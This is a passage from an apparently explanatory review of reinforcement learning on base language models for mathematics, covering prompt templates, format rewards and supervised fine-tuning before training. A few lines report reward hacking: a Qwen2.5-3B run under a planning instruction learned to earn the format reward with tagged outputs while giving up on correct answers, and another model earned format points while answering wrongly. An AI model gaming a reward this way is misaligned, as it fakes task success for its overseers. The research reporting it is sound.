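The same arithmetic applies to the models that Liu and colleagues trained with the Qwen-Math template and released. Their 7B model averages 51.4, which is 24.9 points above the base model with the same template and 13.2 points above the base model with no template. Their 1.5B model averages 42.1, and the two gains are 17.9 and 9.0. About half of the apparent improvement therefore disappears when the base model is tested with the prompt that suits it best. Liu and colleagues mark the no-template scores as the ones that faithfully reflect what the base models can do.

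The half that disappears is only partly format gain, because a template can change how well a model reasons as well as where it writes the answer. A benchmark score combines both effects.

Many training reports use only one prompt, so nobody can make this correction. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a run on Qwen3-4B's base model in which training accuracy rose from 7.1% at the first step to 41.3% at step 50, then levelled off between 50% and 54% after about 150 steps. It calls this the usual pattern for reinforcement learning from a base model. A poorly fitting template would produce such a steep early rise, but the model could equally have picked up some other habit quickly, such as writing longer solutions. A second run under another template would help to distinguish these explanations.

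On the same five benchmarks, the released zero-RL models average 42.1 at 1.5B and 51.4 at 7B, compared with 39.8 and 45.1 for Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions. For competition mathematics, a template and an accuracy reward were therefore a full substitute for instruction tuning. The 7B lead is less substantial than it looks, because over five of its 6.3 points come from eight extra problems solved on AIME.

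### Llama before and after joined text

Zero-RL looks easy on Qwen models, so Liu and colleagues repeated the training on Llama-3.2-3B, a general model that is weak at mathematics. They used the R1 template on three versions of the model. The first was Meta's original, and the second, FineMath, had been pretrained further on mathematical web pages. To make the third, NuminaQA, they pretrained the FineMath version again on problems joined directly to their solutions, as they suspect Alibaba did with Qwen.

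| Base model | Average before training | Average after training | MATH-500 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 6.8 | 6.4 → 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-FineMath | 6.0 | 14.8 | 18.4 → 38.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-NuminaQA | 0.14 | 20.7 | 0.6 → 50.0 |

Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B averages 17.1. The template and reward brought the original base model less than halfway to that score, even though the R1 template had helped a larger Llama model to answer questions. Getting a model to answer helps little if it can't do the mathematics. Only the version trained on questions joined to their solutions scored higher than the instruction-tuned model.

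That version also had the lowest starting score of the three. Its score fell from 6.0 to almost nothing, even though the extra pretraining had taught it more mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had likewise scored zero under the R1 template despite having plenty of ability. This similarity is probably the best evidence for the joined-text hypothesis. A score for NuminaQA without a template would test the hypothesis further, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

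They conclude more broadly that pretraining on mathematics raises the ceiling for reinforcement learning. The final scores support this conclusion but don't show how much of NuminaQA's advantage came from the question-and-answer layout and how much from the mathematics in the solutions, because the new data added both at once.

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested more kinds of data on the same Llama model by varying its *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and the final tuning that uses a smaller, more selective body of text. Replacing a tenth of the mathematical web pages with question–answer pairs did not improve results after reinforcement learning when the answers were short solutions drawn from web documents. Pairs with long worked reasoning helped a great deal. In later trials, results improved as the share of question–answer data rose, up to about 30%.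 So the question–answer layout alone doesn't guarantee better results, and the content and source of the answers matter too. They leave separating the effects of format and content to future work.

### A plain prompt that failed and a longer one that helped

The first experiments in *OctoThinker* used a plain template consisting of the label "Question:", the question, and the label "Answer:". With this template, Qwen2.5-3B improved on every benchmark, and its correct outputs grew steadily longer. The original Llama-3.2-3B typically began with a boxed answer, before any reasoning, and then repeated itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Its scores hardly rose, and its GSM8K score fell.

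The label "Answer:" naturally cues a model to answer immediately, which may explain the box at the start. But Qwen reasoned first under the same label, so the wording can't be the only cause.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues then tried a longer template on a Llama model whose mid-training had included long reasoning examples. They adapted it from the one in Hu and colleagues' *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. It keeps the first three sentences of the R1 template but asks for the answer in a box, without tags. Output length rose smoothly with this template, whereas it had spiked suddenly with the plain one. Benchmark scores still declined late in training, but the researchers kept the longer template for all their later experiments.

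The template alone was evidently not enough for this Llama model, and two other changes helped more. Raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 at step 200 and 8,192 at step 320, kept both length and scores improving through step 400. The second change was to make instruction data 1% of the mid-training mix. Alongside short solutions, this steadied output length and improved scores after about 200 steps. With long reasoning examples, it also raised scores for a while but did not prevent the late decline.

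### Five instructions for the same model

The R1 template asks the model to think before answering, and other instructions might work as well. Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO under five versions of the template in *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. The versions asked the model to think, plan, write code, recall relevant knowledge, or use examples that the prompt didn't contain. Each version used its own tag where the R1 template has the think tag. The model trained on about 30,000 mathematics problems, and the reward weighted accuracy and correct tags equally.

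The table shows average scores on three mathematics benchmarks, one programming benchmark (HumanEval+) and one benchmark of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). The base model averaged 40.6 without any of these instructions.

| Instruction | Prompt only | After training with it |
|---|---|---|
| Think | 39.3 | 47.0 |
| Plan | 37.9 | 45.6 |
| Write code | 37.5 | 46.6 |
| Recall knowledge | 40.2 | 44.0 |
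| Use examples | 26.1 | 47.6 |

Every instruction lowered the untrained model's average, and training under any of them raised it well above the original. The reward curves were nearly the same, with a steep rise over roughly the first 20 steps that Taveekitworachai and colleagues attribute to learning the format. The instruction to use missing examples gave the lowest average before training and the highest after. The low average came from HumanEval+, where the untrained model wrote no code that the test could read and scored 0. After training on mathematics alone, it scored 72.6, the same as the base model without the instruction. Liu and colleagues described the same sequence, in which a prompt suppresses an ability and training restores it.

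The five final averages differ by less than four points, and one AIME problem changes an average by 0.7 points, so their ranking means little. Before training, the model's GPQA score and average output length were identical with each instruction and with none, which suggests that the instructions never reached the model on that test.

The close finish didn't extend to other models. Taveekitworachai and colleagues ran smaller trials, each with the thinking instruction and one alternative:

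- Qwen2.5-3B averaged 31.9 before training. It fell to 24.5 with the thinking instruction and 13.2 with the planning one, which left it at zero on all three mathematics benchmarks. Under the planning instruction, it had learned to collect the format reward with correctly tagged outputs and had stopped pursuing correct answers.
- Llama-3.1-8B started at 7.6 and ended at 10.3 with thinking and 9.4 with planning.
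- Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a version for programming, rose from 31.3 to 44.9 with thinking but only to 33.6 with the instruction to write code.

The coding model's 11-point gap shows that a template can affect a model's performance after training as well as before it. But each instruction came with its own format reward, so neither that gap nor the collapse of the 3B model is purely an effect of wording.

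Each mathematics run in these studies used a single template throughout, so the studies can't show whether training with several templates for the same kind of question would make a model less dependent on the exact wording.

### The prompt Ai2 chose for Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes reinforcement learning directly on the Olmo 3 base model. Ai2 knew exactly what was in the model's training data, so it was better placed to choose a template. Before the reinforcement learning, it compared several prompts by pass@k. Simple prompts did far better than templates with think tags, which Ai2 attributes to having kept most special formatting out of the mid-training data. This result agrees with Liu and colleagues, and it comes from a model whose data anyone can inspect.

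The chosen mathematics prompt is plain text. It begins with instructions to solve the problem step by step and give the result on the last line after "Answer:", followed by the question and a reminder about the answer line. Ai2 also removed requests for \boxed{} from its test prompts to make them resemble the training prompt.

That last step avoids a different mismatch, between training and testing. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mismatched templates lower scores on some tasks. With the R1 template, its base model scored 47.84 and its instruction-tuned model 54.56, both higher than with mismatched templates. In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to use think and answer tags, and they warn that the resulting scores can be lower than those developers publish for the untrained models with a boxed answer.

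Even Ai2's prompt was an awkward fit, because Olmo-3-7B's base model tends to finish the prompt's text when it should be starting on the problem. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) prints the prompt and lists the most likely first tokens of the model's output. The reminder at the end of the prompt has no full stop. The model usually adds one and starts a new line, but in at least a fifth of cases it continues the sentence with words such as "and", "in" or "without".

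The model's accuracy depends a good deal on how it finishes that sentence. Half of its correct outputs on MATH-500 begin with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14% of its incorrect ones. When Wang, Dravid and colleagues supplied this opening together with the word "Okay", accuracy rose from 42% to 78% without further training. The version that Ai2 had trained by reinforcement learning scored 75% without the supplied opening. On Qwen3-14B, with a prompt that asks for a boxed answer, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of a trained version.

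GRPO training raised the probability of these openings from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. The trained and untrained models differed most in predicting the first two tokens. After that, they largely agreed on the next token when given the same preceding text. Supplying the opening had about the same effect as 100 training steps on Olmo and 50 on Qwen.

So in these runs, reinforcement learning mostly taught the model how to begin its reply to a particular prompt. That would help to explain why GSM8K was enough for Liu and colleagues under a fitting template, since easy questions can teach an opening as well as hard ones. It also suggests that some of what a better prompt recovers may be more than format gain. Olmo's outputs after "Okay" were longer and nearly always included some checking, and they were more accurate even when Wang, Dravid and colleagues cut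 all outputs to the same length.

### Why the same prompt suits one model and not another

Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested their models under two prompts, Ai2's and the boxed one. To find good openings without an answer key, they sampled 16 outputs for each of 30 problems and measured the entropy of the final answers in bits, which is 0 if all 16 answers agree and 4 if all differ. The table gives the average entropy with no opening supplied.

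| Base model | Boxed prompt | Ai2's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 2.06 | 1.46 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 1.85 | 1.31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.69 | 1.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.87 | 1.69 |

Both Olmo models were more consistent under Ai2's prompt, while both Qwen models were more consistent under the boxed prompt. Consistency is only a rough guide to accuracy, since a model can repeat a wrong answer. But the difference between the model families fits the results of Liu and colleagues, and it makes it unlikely that one template is best for all base models.

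Because Olmo's training data is open, Wang, Dravid and colleagues could also test the cause directly. In the mid-training data, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples, which were written by other models. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of that data and repeated the mid-training. When they started the model's output with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited sample. In a further edit, they replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. Because "Okay" now preceded questions in those documents, the model responded to it by writing a new question instead of answering the one it was given, and its accuracy with that opening fell to 0.2%.

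The words of a template can work in the same way. Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the mid-training data and then put "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt, without supplying any opening. Accuracy was 17%, compared with 6% for a model trained on the original data. The model trained on the edited data scored 15% with "Think step by step". These scores are low because the mid-training was short, but the nonsense phrase did as well as the real instruction. The think tags and the description of an assistant in the R1 template presumably depend on similar associations, which would vary with each company's training data.

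A template can only use associations that the model has. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that none of the openings they tried helped Llama-3.1-8B. They note that this matches the small gains others have reported from reinforcement learning on Llama models.

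## SimpleRL-Zoo: removing the format reward and adding supervised fine-tuning

The weak results on Llama leave open whether zero-RL works well only on base models that saw many answered questions in pretraining. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng and colleagues applied one training recipe to ten base models from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. On some of these models, they also tried two changes to the recipe: a strict penalty for answers outside the required format, and a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. Both changes lowered the final scores.

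### Two prompts, chosen by model strength

In early trials, the weaker models wrote a lot of irrelevant or nonsensical text when given a prompt with several instructions, which made training unstable. Zeng and colleagues therefore gave a plain prompt to four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models) and a chat prompt to the other six.

The plain prompt consists of the label "Question:", the problem, the label "Answer:" and the opening words "Let's think step by step." The chat prompt is close to the Qwen-Math template, but its system message only describes the model as a helpful assistant. The request for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer comes after the problem in the user's turn.

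The last line probably accounts for much of the plain prompt's effect. In the *OctoThinker* experiments, a prompt that ended at "Answer:" led Llama-3.2-3B to box an answer at once and then repeat itself. The plain prompt here supplies the first words of the solution for the model to continue, which is a kind of prefilling with ordinary words instead of a tag. It's unclear how much this helped, because the published results don't show any model under both prompts.

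Both prompts still depend on an answer extractor. The plain prompt, used for four models, had no instruction to box the final answer, so the extractor had to find it in whatever text the models wrote. The extractor can itself impose a format, and in the re-scoring experiments in *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), zero-RL models boxed their answers more often than their base models did.

### What a reward for correctness alone achieved

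Zeng and colleagues trained all ten models with GRPO on about 8,000 problems each, with eight outputs per question and only an accuracy reward. They took the problems from GSM8K and MATH and sorted them into easy, medium and hard sets to suit models of different strength. The table gives six of the models' average scores, in percent, on GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

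| Base model | Prompt | Training problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Plain | Easy | 5.3 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | Easy | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Plain | Hard | 18.5 | 36.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Chat | Easy | 11.3 | 29.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Chat | Hard | 27.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chat | Hard | 40.3 | 55.2 |

The other four models also improved, so zero-RL is not limited to Qwen. But weak and strong models improved differently, which the averages don't show. More than half of Llama's gain came from GSM8K, where its score rose from 39.7% to 79.2%. GSM8K has grade-school problems like those in much of the easy training set. Llama's MATH-500 score rose only from 13.6% to 23.0%, and the model solved no AIME problems before or after training. Mistral-Small-24B improved on every benchmark, and its MATH-500 score rose from 43.6% to 70.6%.

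Each base model was tested with its training prompt, so part of these gains may come from low starting scores. The reported MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training ranges from 52.4% in an earlier blog post by Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) to 63.6% in *SimpleRL-Zoo* and 69.0% in a test by Liu and colleagues that used no template. The *SimpleRL-Zoo* version scored 80.2% after training, a gain of 17 points over the paper's own starting score and 11 over the score without a template.

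For Mistral-Small-24B, there is some evidence that the gain goes beyond format. Zeng and colleagues compared the base and trained models by pass@k on AIME and AMC problems, and the trained model led by 13 to 30 points for values of *k* up to 128. If the base model could solve the same problems but often wrote the answer in the wrong place, it would usually write it in the right place at least once in 128 attempts, and the gap would nearly close. This reasoning would fail for a base model that hardly ever wrote answers in the right place, but this one already scored 43.6% on MATH-500 under the same prompt.

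The correctness reward also seems to have taught most models to end their outputs. Early in training, the base models often kept generating until they hit the length limit. For most models, the share of outputs cut off at the limit stayed below 5% during training, even as the finished outputs grew longer. Mistral-7B was the exception. Many of its outputs ran to the limit and were incoherent text in a mixture of languages, although its average score had more than tripled.

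### A score of −1 for a missing box

Zeng and colleagues compared their usual reward with a stricter one that gives −1 to any output without the required format, such as a final answer in \boxed{}. With the stricter reward, Llama-3.1-8B's outputs quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. Its best score was also lower than with the usual reward.

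The four outputs from the odd-numbers example help to explain Llama's collapse. This time the required format is a box instead of tags, and the extractor can read an answer with or without one. Zeng and colleagues don't specify what the strict rule gives a wrong answer inside a box. Their usual reward gives every wrong answer 0. If the strict rule keeps that score, the rewards are:

- 400, boxed: 1
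- 400, not boxed: −1
- 380, boxed: 0
- 380, not boxed: −1

The mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83, so the advantages are about +1.51, −0.90, +0.30 and −0.90. GRPO makes the wrong boxed answer more likely and the correct unboxed answer less likely. It gives the correct unboxed answer the same advantage as the wrong unboxed one, so the reasoning that led to 400 gets no credit.

A weak model can do much worse than this. Suppose a group of eight outputs contains two correct answers without a box, one wrong answer in a box and five wrong answers without one. Under the strict rule, the boxed wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven, including both correct ones, get −0.38. If the reward depended only on correctness, the two correct outputs would each get +1.73 and the rest −0.58. This invented example matches Zeng and colleagues' explanation that many base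 models can't follow the format at first, so the rule penalizes many correct attempts.

Llama's usual prompt may have made matters worse, because it never mentions a box. If Llama kept that prompt in this comparison, it was penalized for breaking a rule that appeared nowhere in its input. The published description doesn't make clear which prompt it used.

Qwen's decline needs a different explanation. As with the tags, the rule has no effect once every output in a group has a box. It still matters when an output has no box because it reached the length limit before its answer. Suppose a group has four correct boxed answers, three wrong boxed answers and one output that the limit cut off. With correctness alone, the cut-off output and the three wrong answers all get −1. Under the strict rule, the cut-off output gets −1.98 and the wrong answers only −0.54. This difference could favor quick answers,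 even wrong ones, over long attempts that might be cut off, which would fit the shorter reasoning. Zeng and colleagues don't test this, and attribute the decline more generally to rigid rules that limit exploration.

### Softer rules about format

Other projects score the same four cases differently. *LIMR* (2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the proper format and −1 for a formatting error. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts a penalty between 0 and 1 for bad formatting, so a correct answer in the wrong format still earns some reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends multiplying the format score by the correctness score instead of adding them, after a model learned to earn format points while answering incorrectly.

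The table applies GRPO's formula to the four outputs under each rule. The subtracted penalty is 0.5, and the −1 in *LIMR* is assumed to also cover a correct answer with a formatting error.

| Rule | Right, boxed | Right, unboxed | Wrong, boxed | Wrong, unboxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Strict: −1 without a box | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
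| *LIMR*: 1, −0.5 or −1 | +1.68 | −0.76 | −0.15 | −0.76 |
| Correctness minus 0.5 without a box | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Correctness times format | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

GRPO compares only the differences within a group, so subtracting half a point for a missing box gives the same advantages as adding half a point for a box. The problem with the strict rule is that it scores a correct answer without a box below a wrong answer with one, not that it uses a penalty. With the smaller penalty, the correct answer still scores higher.

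Multiplying the format and correctness rewards gives a boxed wrong answer a reward of zero. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are zero, so the model can't learn the format while getting worse at mathematics. But a correct answer without a box also scores zero, so this rule would not have protected Llama's correct unboxed answers either.

The comparison in *SimpleRL-Zoo* covers two models and one size of penalty. It is good evidence against a rule that puts format above correctness, but much weaker evidence about a small bonus or DeepSeek's equal weighting. However, the models in the main runs did well without any format reward, and Hu and colleagues did not need one either.

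### Several templates in one run

All these runs used a single prompt per model. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) mixed 13 templates in one run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found the format reward useful. Some of their templates ask for think and answer tags, some for a separate checking step in its own tags, and some only for step-by-step reasoning with a boxed answer. Each question gets one randomly drawn template for all eight outputs, so GRPO compares outputs generated from the same prompt. Each template has its own format reward, added to the accuracy reward. The training problems were MATH levels 3 to 5, the same levels as the hard set in *SimpleRL-Zoo*.

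When Lu and colleagues removed the format rewards and kept the 13 templates, accuracy was lower throughout and training collapsed at about 1,500 steps. With the format rewards, the model was still improving after 2,000 steps. Without them, it largely ignored the instructions and wrote the same free-form solution under every template, probably because the accuracy reward depended only on a correct answer in a box and not on the other tags.

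The rewards also gave partial credit for each tag and ignored the order of the tags. Lu and colleagues found that stricter pattern matching was unnecessary. An output could lose some format points and still earn full marks for a correct boxed answer.

The trained model scored about equally well under different templates, so mixing them seems to reduce a model's dependence on exact wording. The gain in accuracy was modest, with a best average of 45.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.6% for ordinary GRPO with one template. A format reward therefore seems useful when the model should follow several formats, and less necessary in a run with one prompt and a readable answer.

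### Short solutions before reinforcement learning

A little supervised fine-tuning seems like the obvious remedy for a base model whose main weakness is that it doesn't follow instructions. Zeng and colleagues tested this on Mistral-Small-24B. They fine-tuned it on about 15,000 short worked solutions from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems, and saved the model after 100 and 500 steps. They then applied the same reinforcement learning to both versions and to the base model.

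Fine-tuning gave the model a much better start, but during reinforcement learning the base model overtook both fine-tuned versions and reached an average of 49.6%. The version fine-tuned for 100 steps peaked at 47.3%, and the version fine-tuned for 500 steps peaked at 40.3%. Both also wrote shorter outputs than the base model.

Zeng and colleagues also used the language model GPT-4o to identify behaviours in the outputs such as verifying a result or going back to try another approach. When reinforcement learning started from the base model, the share of outputs with such behaviours rose from almost zero to about half. These behaviours peaked lower when it started from a model fine-tuned for 100 steps. With 500 steps of fine-tuning, verification and the listing of cases declined late in reinforcement learning.

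One possible explanation is that the problems used for fine-tuning came from GSM8K and MATH, as did those used for reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models may already have known many of the answers, and a model learns nothing from a group of outputs that are all correct. But a second experiment makes it unlikely that this is the only cause. Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with OpenHermes-2.5, a widely used general instruction dataset that is much closer to the data used in ordinary instruction tuning. Each step used 512 examples. The table gives the scores at the best point in 100 iterations of reinforcement learning.

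| Fine-tuning steps | Average | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.6 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 45.0 |
| 10 | 48.2 | 93.0 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| 20 | 44.6 | 92.6 | 65.2 | 38.4 |
| 200 | 38.9 | 90.3 | 59.0 | 26.9 |
| 1,000 | 34.4 | 88.9 | 48.8 | 18.1 |
| 4,000 | 34.0 | 87.7 | 52.0 | 21.6 |

Almost all of the loss is on harder problems. After 4,000 steps, about five passes through the data, the GSM8K score is only four points lower, while the AMC score has fallen by more than half. A short, direct solution is usually enough for a grade-school problem, but competition problems more often need a second attempt or a check.

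Ten steps of fine-tuning hardly lower the final score. Most of the 1.4-point difference comes from AIME, where the base run's 16.7% is from a single attempt at 30 problems. Averaged over 32 attempts, that run scored 13.1% on AIME, which would bring its overall average to 49.0, less than a point above the model with ten steps. Ten steps amount to about 5,000 examples, and Hewitt and colleagues had used only about 1,000 responses to teach a base model to answer requests passably. A brief round of instruction tuning might therefore teach a model the basics of answering requests without much harm, but on this model it didn't raise the final score either.

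Fine-tuning probably limits the performance that reinforcement learning can reach by making the model's outputs too alike. Training on thousands of short solutions without any checking makes checking rarer, so GRPO has less of it to reinforce. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) supports this explanation. Its method limits how far fine-tuning moves the model from its starting point, which leaves more variety in the outputs. In reinforcement learning, a model prepared this way improved slowly at first, then overtook a model with standard fine-tuning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that an early checkpoint can be a better starting point for reinforcement learning than a later one, even though longer fine-tuning is better when no reinforcement learning follows.

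In slides for a talk, *SimpleRL*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) link this result to past failures of reinforcement learning. Before DeepSeek-R1, researchers usually fine-tuned models on short solutions before applying reinforcement learning. If that step removed the variety that reinforcement learning needs, it could have hidden what the method was able to do. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one base model.

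### Weaker models and longer solutions

Mistral-Small-24B was also a rather favourable case for skipping fine-tuning. It was one of the six models that could handle the chat prompt, so it had less to learn from instruction data than Llama-3.1-8B would have. Zeng and colleagues don't report the same test on any of the four models that needed the plain prompt.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) gives a reason to expect a different result there. It studies Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Llama base models first took the shortcut of producing only the right format. Even after they got past this, they mostly guessed one expression and padded it with repeated answers or gibberish. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B for only about 50 small updates on examples with the right tags. After that, reinforcement learning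 went much as it had for the models in the main experiments. When a model can't otherwise start learning, the benefit of brief fine-tuning on format may outweigh the loss of variety.

The negative result came from fine-tuning on short NuminaMath solutions, and it doesn't extend to long solutions that contain checks and second attempts. The earlier blog post by Zeng and colleagues covers that case on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 8,000 MATH problems and PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

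| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 30.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the MATH examples, no reinforcement learning | 26.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 48.8 |
| Fine-tuning on long reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 50.9 |

Here fine-tuning came out ahead by 2.1 points. The fine-tuned model did better on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, equally well on AMC, and worse on AIME by two problems out of 30. The lead is small, and the experiment differs from the Mistral one in base model, reinforcement learning method and solution length, so the two results can't be compared directly. But it shows that supervised fine-tuning need not limit the performance a model can reach through reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues suggest using long reasoning examples as one way to prepare a model without restricting what it explores.

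The amount of such data could also change the result. According to *Through the Valley* (2025), some projects use at most 10,000 long examples to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, while others start from models trained on more than 100,000. The blog post's 8,000 examples are at the smaller scale, closer to the few thousand general examples that did little harm to Mistral-Small-24B.

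## Training on a reward for format alone

An accuracy reward gives credit only to answers that are both correct and readable, so a model learns about content and form together. Training on a format reward alone separates the two, because a boxed answer scores the same whether it is right or wrong. If accuracy on test questions still rises, the model has improved without any feedback on whether its answers were correct, and part of the gain from ordinary zero-RL may be the same improvement. This test can show that a reward for form is enough to produce a certain gain, but an accuracy reward might produce its own gain by another route.

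### A reward for a valid box

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and the Qwen-Math template. Their format reward is 1 if the output contains a box with valid mathematics and 0 otherwise. A symbolic mathematics program checks the contents, so an empty box or a garbled expression such as "x +* 2" scores 0. They also trained the model with an ordinary accuracy reward on the same 17,000 competition problems.

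Before training, the model averaged 36.6% on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023. The accuracy reward raised this to 53.0% and the format reward to 51.6%. The two runs improved at the same rate for about the first 15 steps (fewer than 2,000 questions), which accounted for more than 85% of the total improvement. After that, the format run barely improved through step 100.

The table shows the same comparison for every model Xin and colleagues trained. The last column gives the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the accuracy reward.

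| Model | Before | Format reward | Accuracy reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (*OctoThinker* version) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

The share is high for the Qwen models and much lower for Llama and Mathstral, a mathematics model from the Mistral family. DeepSeek-Math is an extreme case because it solved only 1% of MATH-500 under the Qwen-Math template before training. Almost any change that led it to give readable answers would have looked like a large gain.

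The Qwen models' starting scores also understate their ability. With the Qwen-Math template, Xin and colleagues measured 50.8% on MATH-500 for the untrained 7B model, which rose to 72.6% after training with the format reward and 74.6% with the accuracy reward. Liu and colleagues had measured 69.0% for the same untrained model with no template, under nearly the same test conditions. Removing the template, without any training, would therefore have produced about 18 of the 22 points that the format reward added.

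The method of choosing tokens also affects the score. When Xin and colleagues sampled with some randomness instead of always taking the likeliest token, the untrained model scored 61.7% on MATH-500. A model that always takes the likeliest token can get stuck in a loop, and the early outputs did contain a lot of repetition, including several boxes in a row. The repetition had largely disappeared by step 15. What Xin and colleagues call format learning therefore seems to include stopping (job 2 of instruction tuning) as well as putting the answer in the right place (job 3).

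Another experiment added a reward for length, which peaks when an output uses half of the available tokens and turns negative near the limit. An output without a valid box could not receive a positive reward, whatever its length. Training on format and length together reached an average of 56.8%, higher than training on the accuracy reward, although two extra AIME problems account for more than half of the lead. A simpler bonus that kept rising with length failed badly, and by step 54 the token limit was cutting off 52.9% of the outputs.

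Neither reward appears to have widened the range of problems the model could solve. On MATH-500, pass@64 was 94.0% before training, 94.0% after training on format and 94.4% after training on accuracy.

### Why imitating well-formed outputs works as well as GRPO

If the model is only learning a format, supervised fine-tuning might teach it just as well. Xin and colleagues compared GRPO with two kinds of fine-tuning. In *offline SFT*, the model imitated the worked solutions supplied with the MATH problems. In *online SFT*, the model generated its own outputs throughout training and learned to imitate only those with a valid format, whether or not the answer was right. The scores are for MATH-500 with random sampling. The last column divides answer accuracy by format accuracy, which gives the accuracy of the well-formatted outputs if hardly any other outputs counted as correct.

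| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Valid format | Correct answer | Correct among well-formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 61.7 | 71 |
| GRPO, format reward | 96.3 | 70.1 | 73 |
| Online SFT on well-formed outputs | 95.0 | 71.3 | 75 |
| GRPO, accuracy reward | 95.0 | 74.0 | 78 |
| Offline SFT on MATH solutions | 88.7 | 51.3 | 58 |

GRPO with the format reward and online SFT finish about a point apart because they train the model to do almost the same thing, using the same outputs. If seven of the eight outputs in a group have valid boxes, online SFT raises the probability of those seven and doesn't train on the eighth, while GRPO gives each of the seven an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth −2.65. But probabilities have to add up to 1, so making well-formed outputs more likely also makes malformed ones less likely, even though online SFT never trains on them.

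The match is exact on average, if one ignores GRPO's limit on step size and assumes a large group. Let *p* be the probability that the model's output to a question is well formed, and let ∇*p* be the change in the model's parameters that raises *p* fastest. The average updates are

$$\text{online SFT: } \frac{\nabla p}{p} \qquad\qquad \text{GRPO: } \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

For any one question, both methods' updates point in the same direction and differ only in size. At the starting format accuracy of 87.3%, GRPO's update is about 2.6 times as large. Both methods can only reinforce a format the model already produces, and this model used it in most of its outputs before training.

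In offline SFT, the model trains on examples someone else wrote, so it has to imitate their steps and level of detail as well as the boxed answer format. Over 100 training steps, its format accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, and its answer accuracy fell by more than 10. In online SFT, the model keeps its own way of solving problems. Xin and colleagues also attribute online SFT's advantage to learning from the model's current outputs.

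The last column of the table also suggests how much of the gain from an accuracy reward comes from better formatting. If well-formed outputs had stayed 71% accurate, the rise in format accuracy alone would have added about six of the 8.4 points gained with the format reward, but only about five of the 12.3 gained with the accuracy reward. So under random sampling, more than half of the improvement with the accuracy reward came from better answers within the right format.

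### One problem and no correct answers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail, copied to fill each batch. With an accuracy reward, the model's MATH-500 score doubled, almost matching the score from training on 1,209 problems. Since one problem can hardly teach much mathematics, they asked whether the training was just correcting the format.

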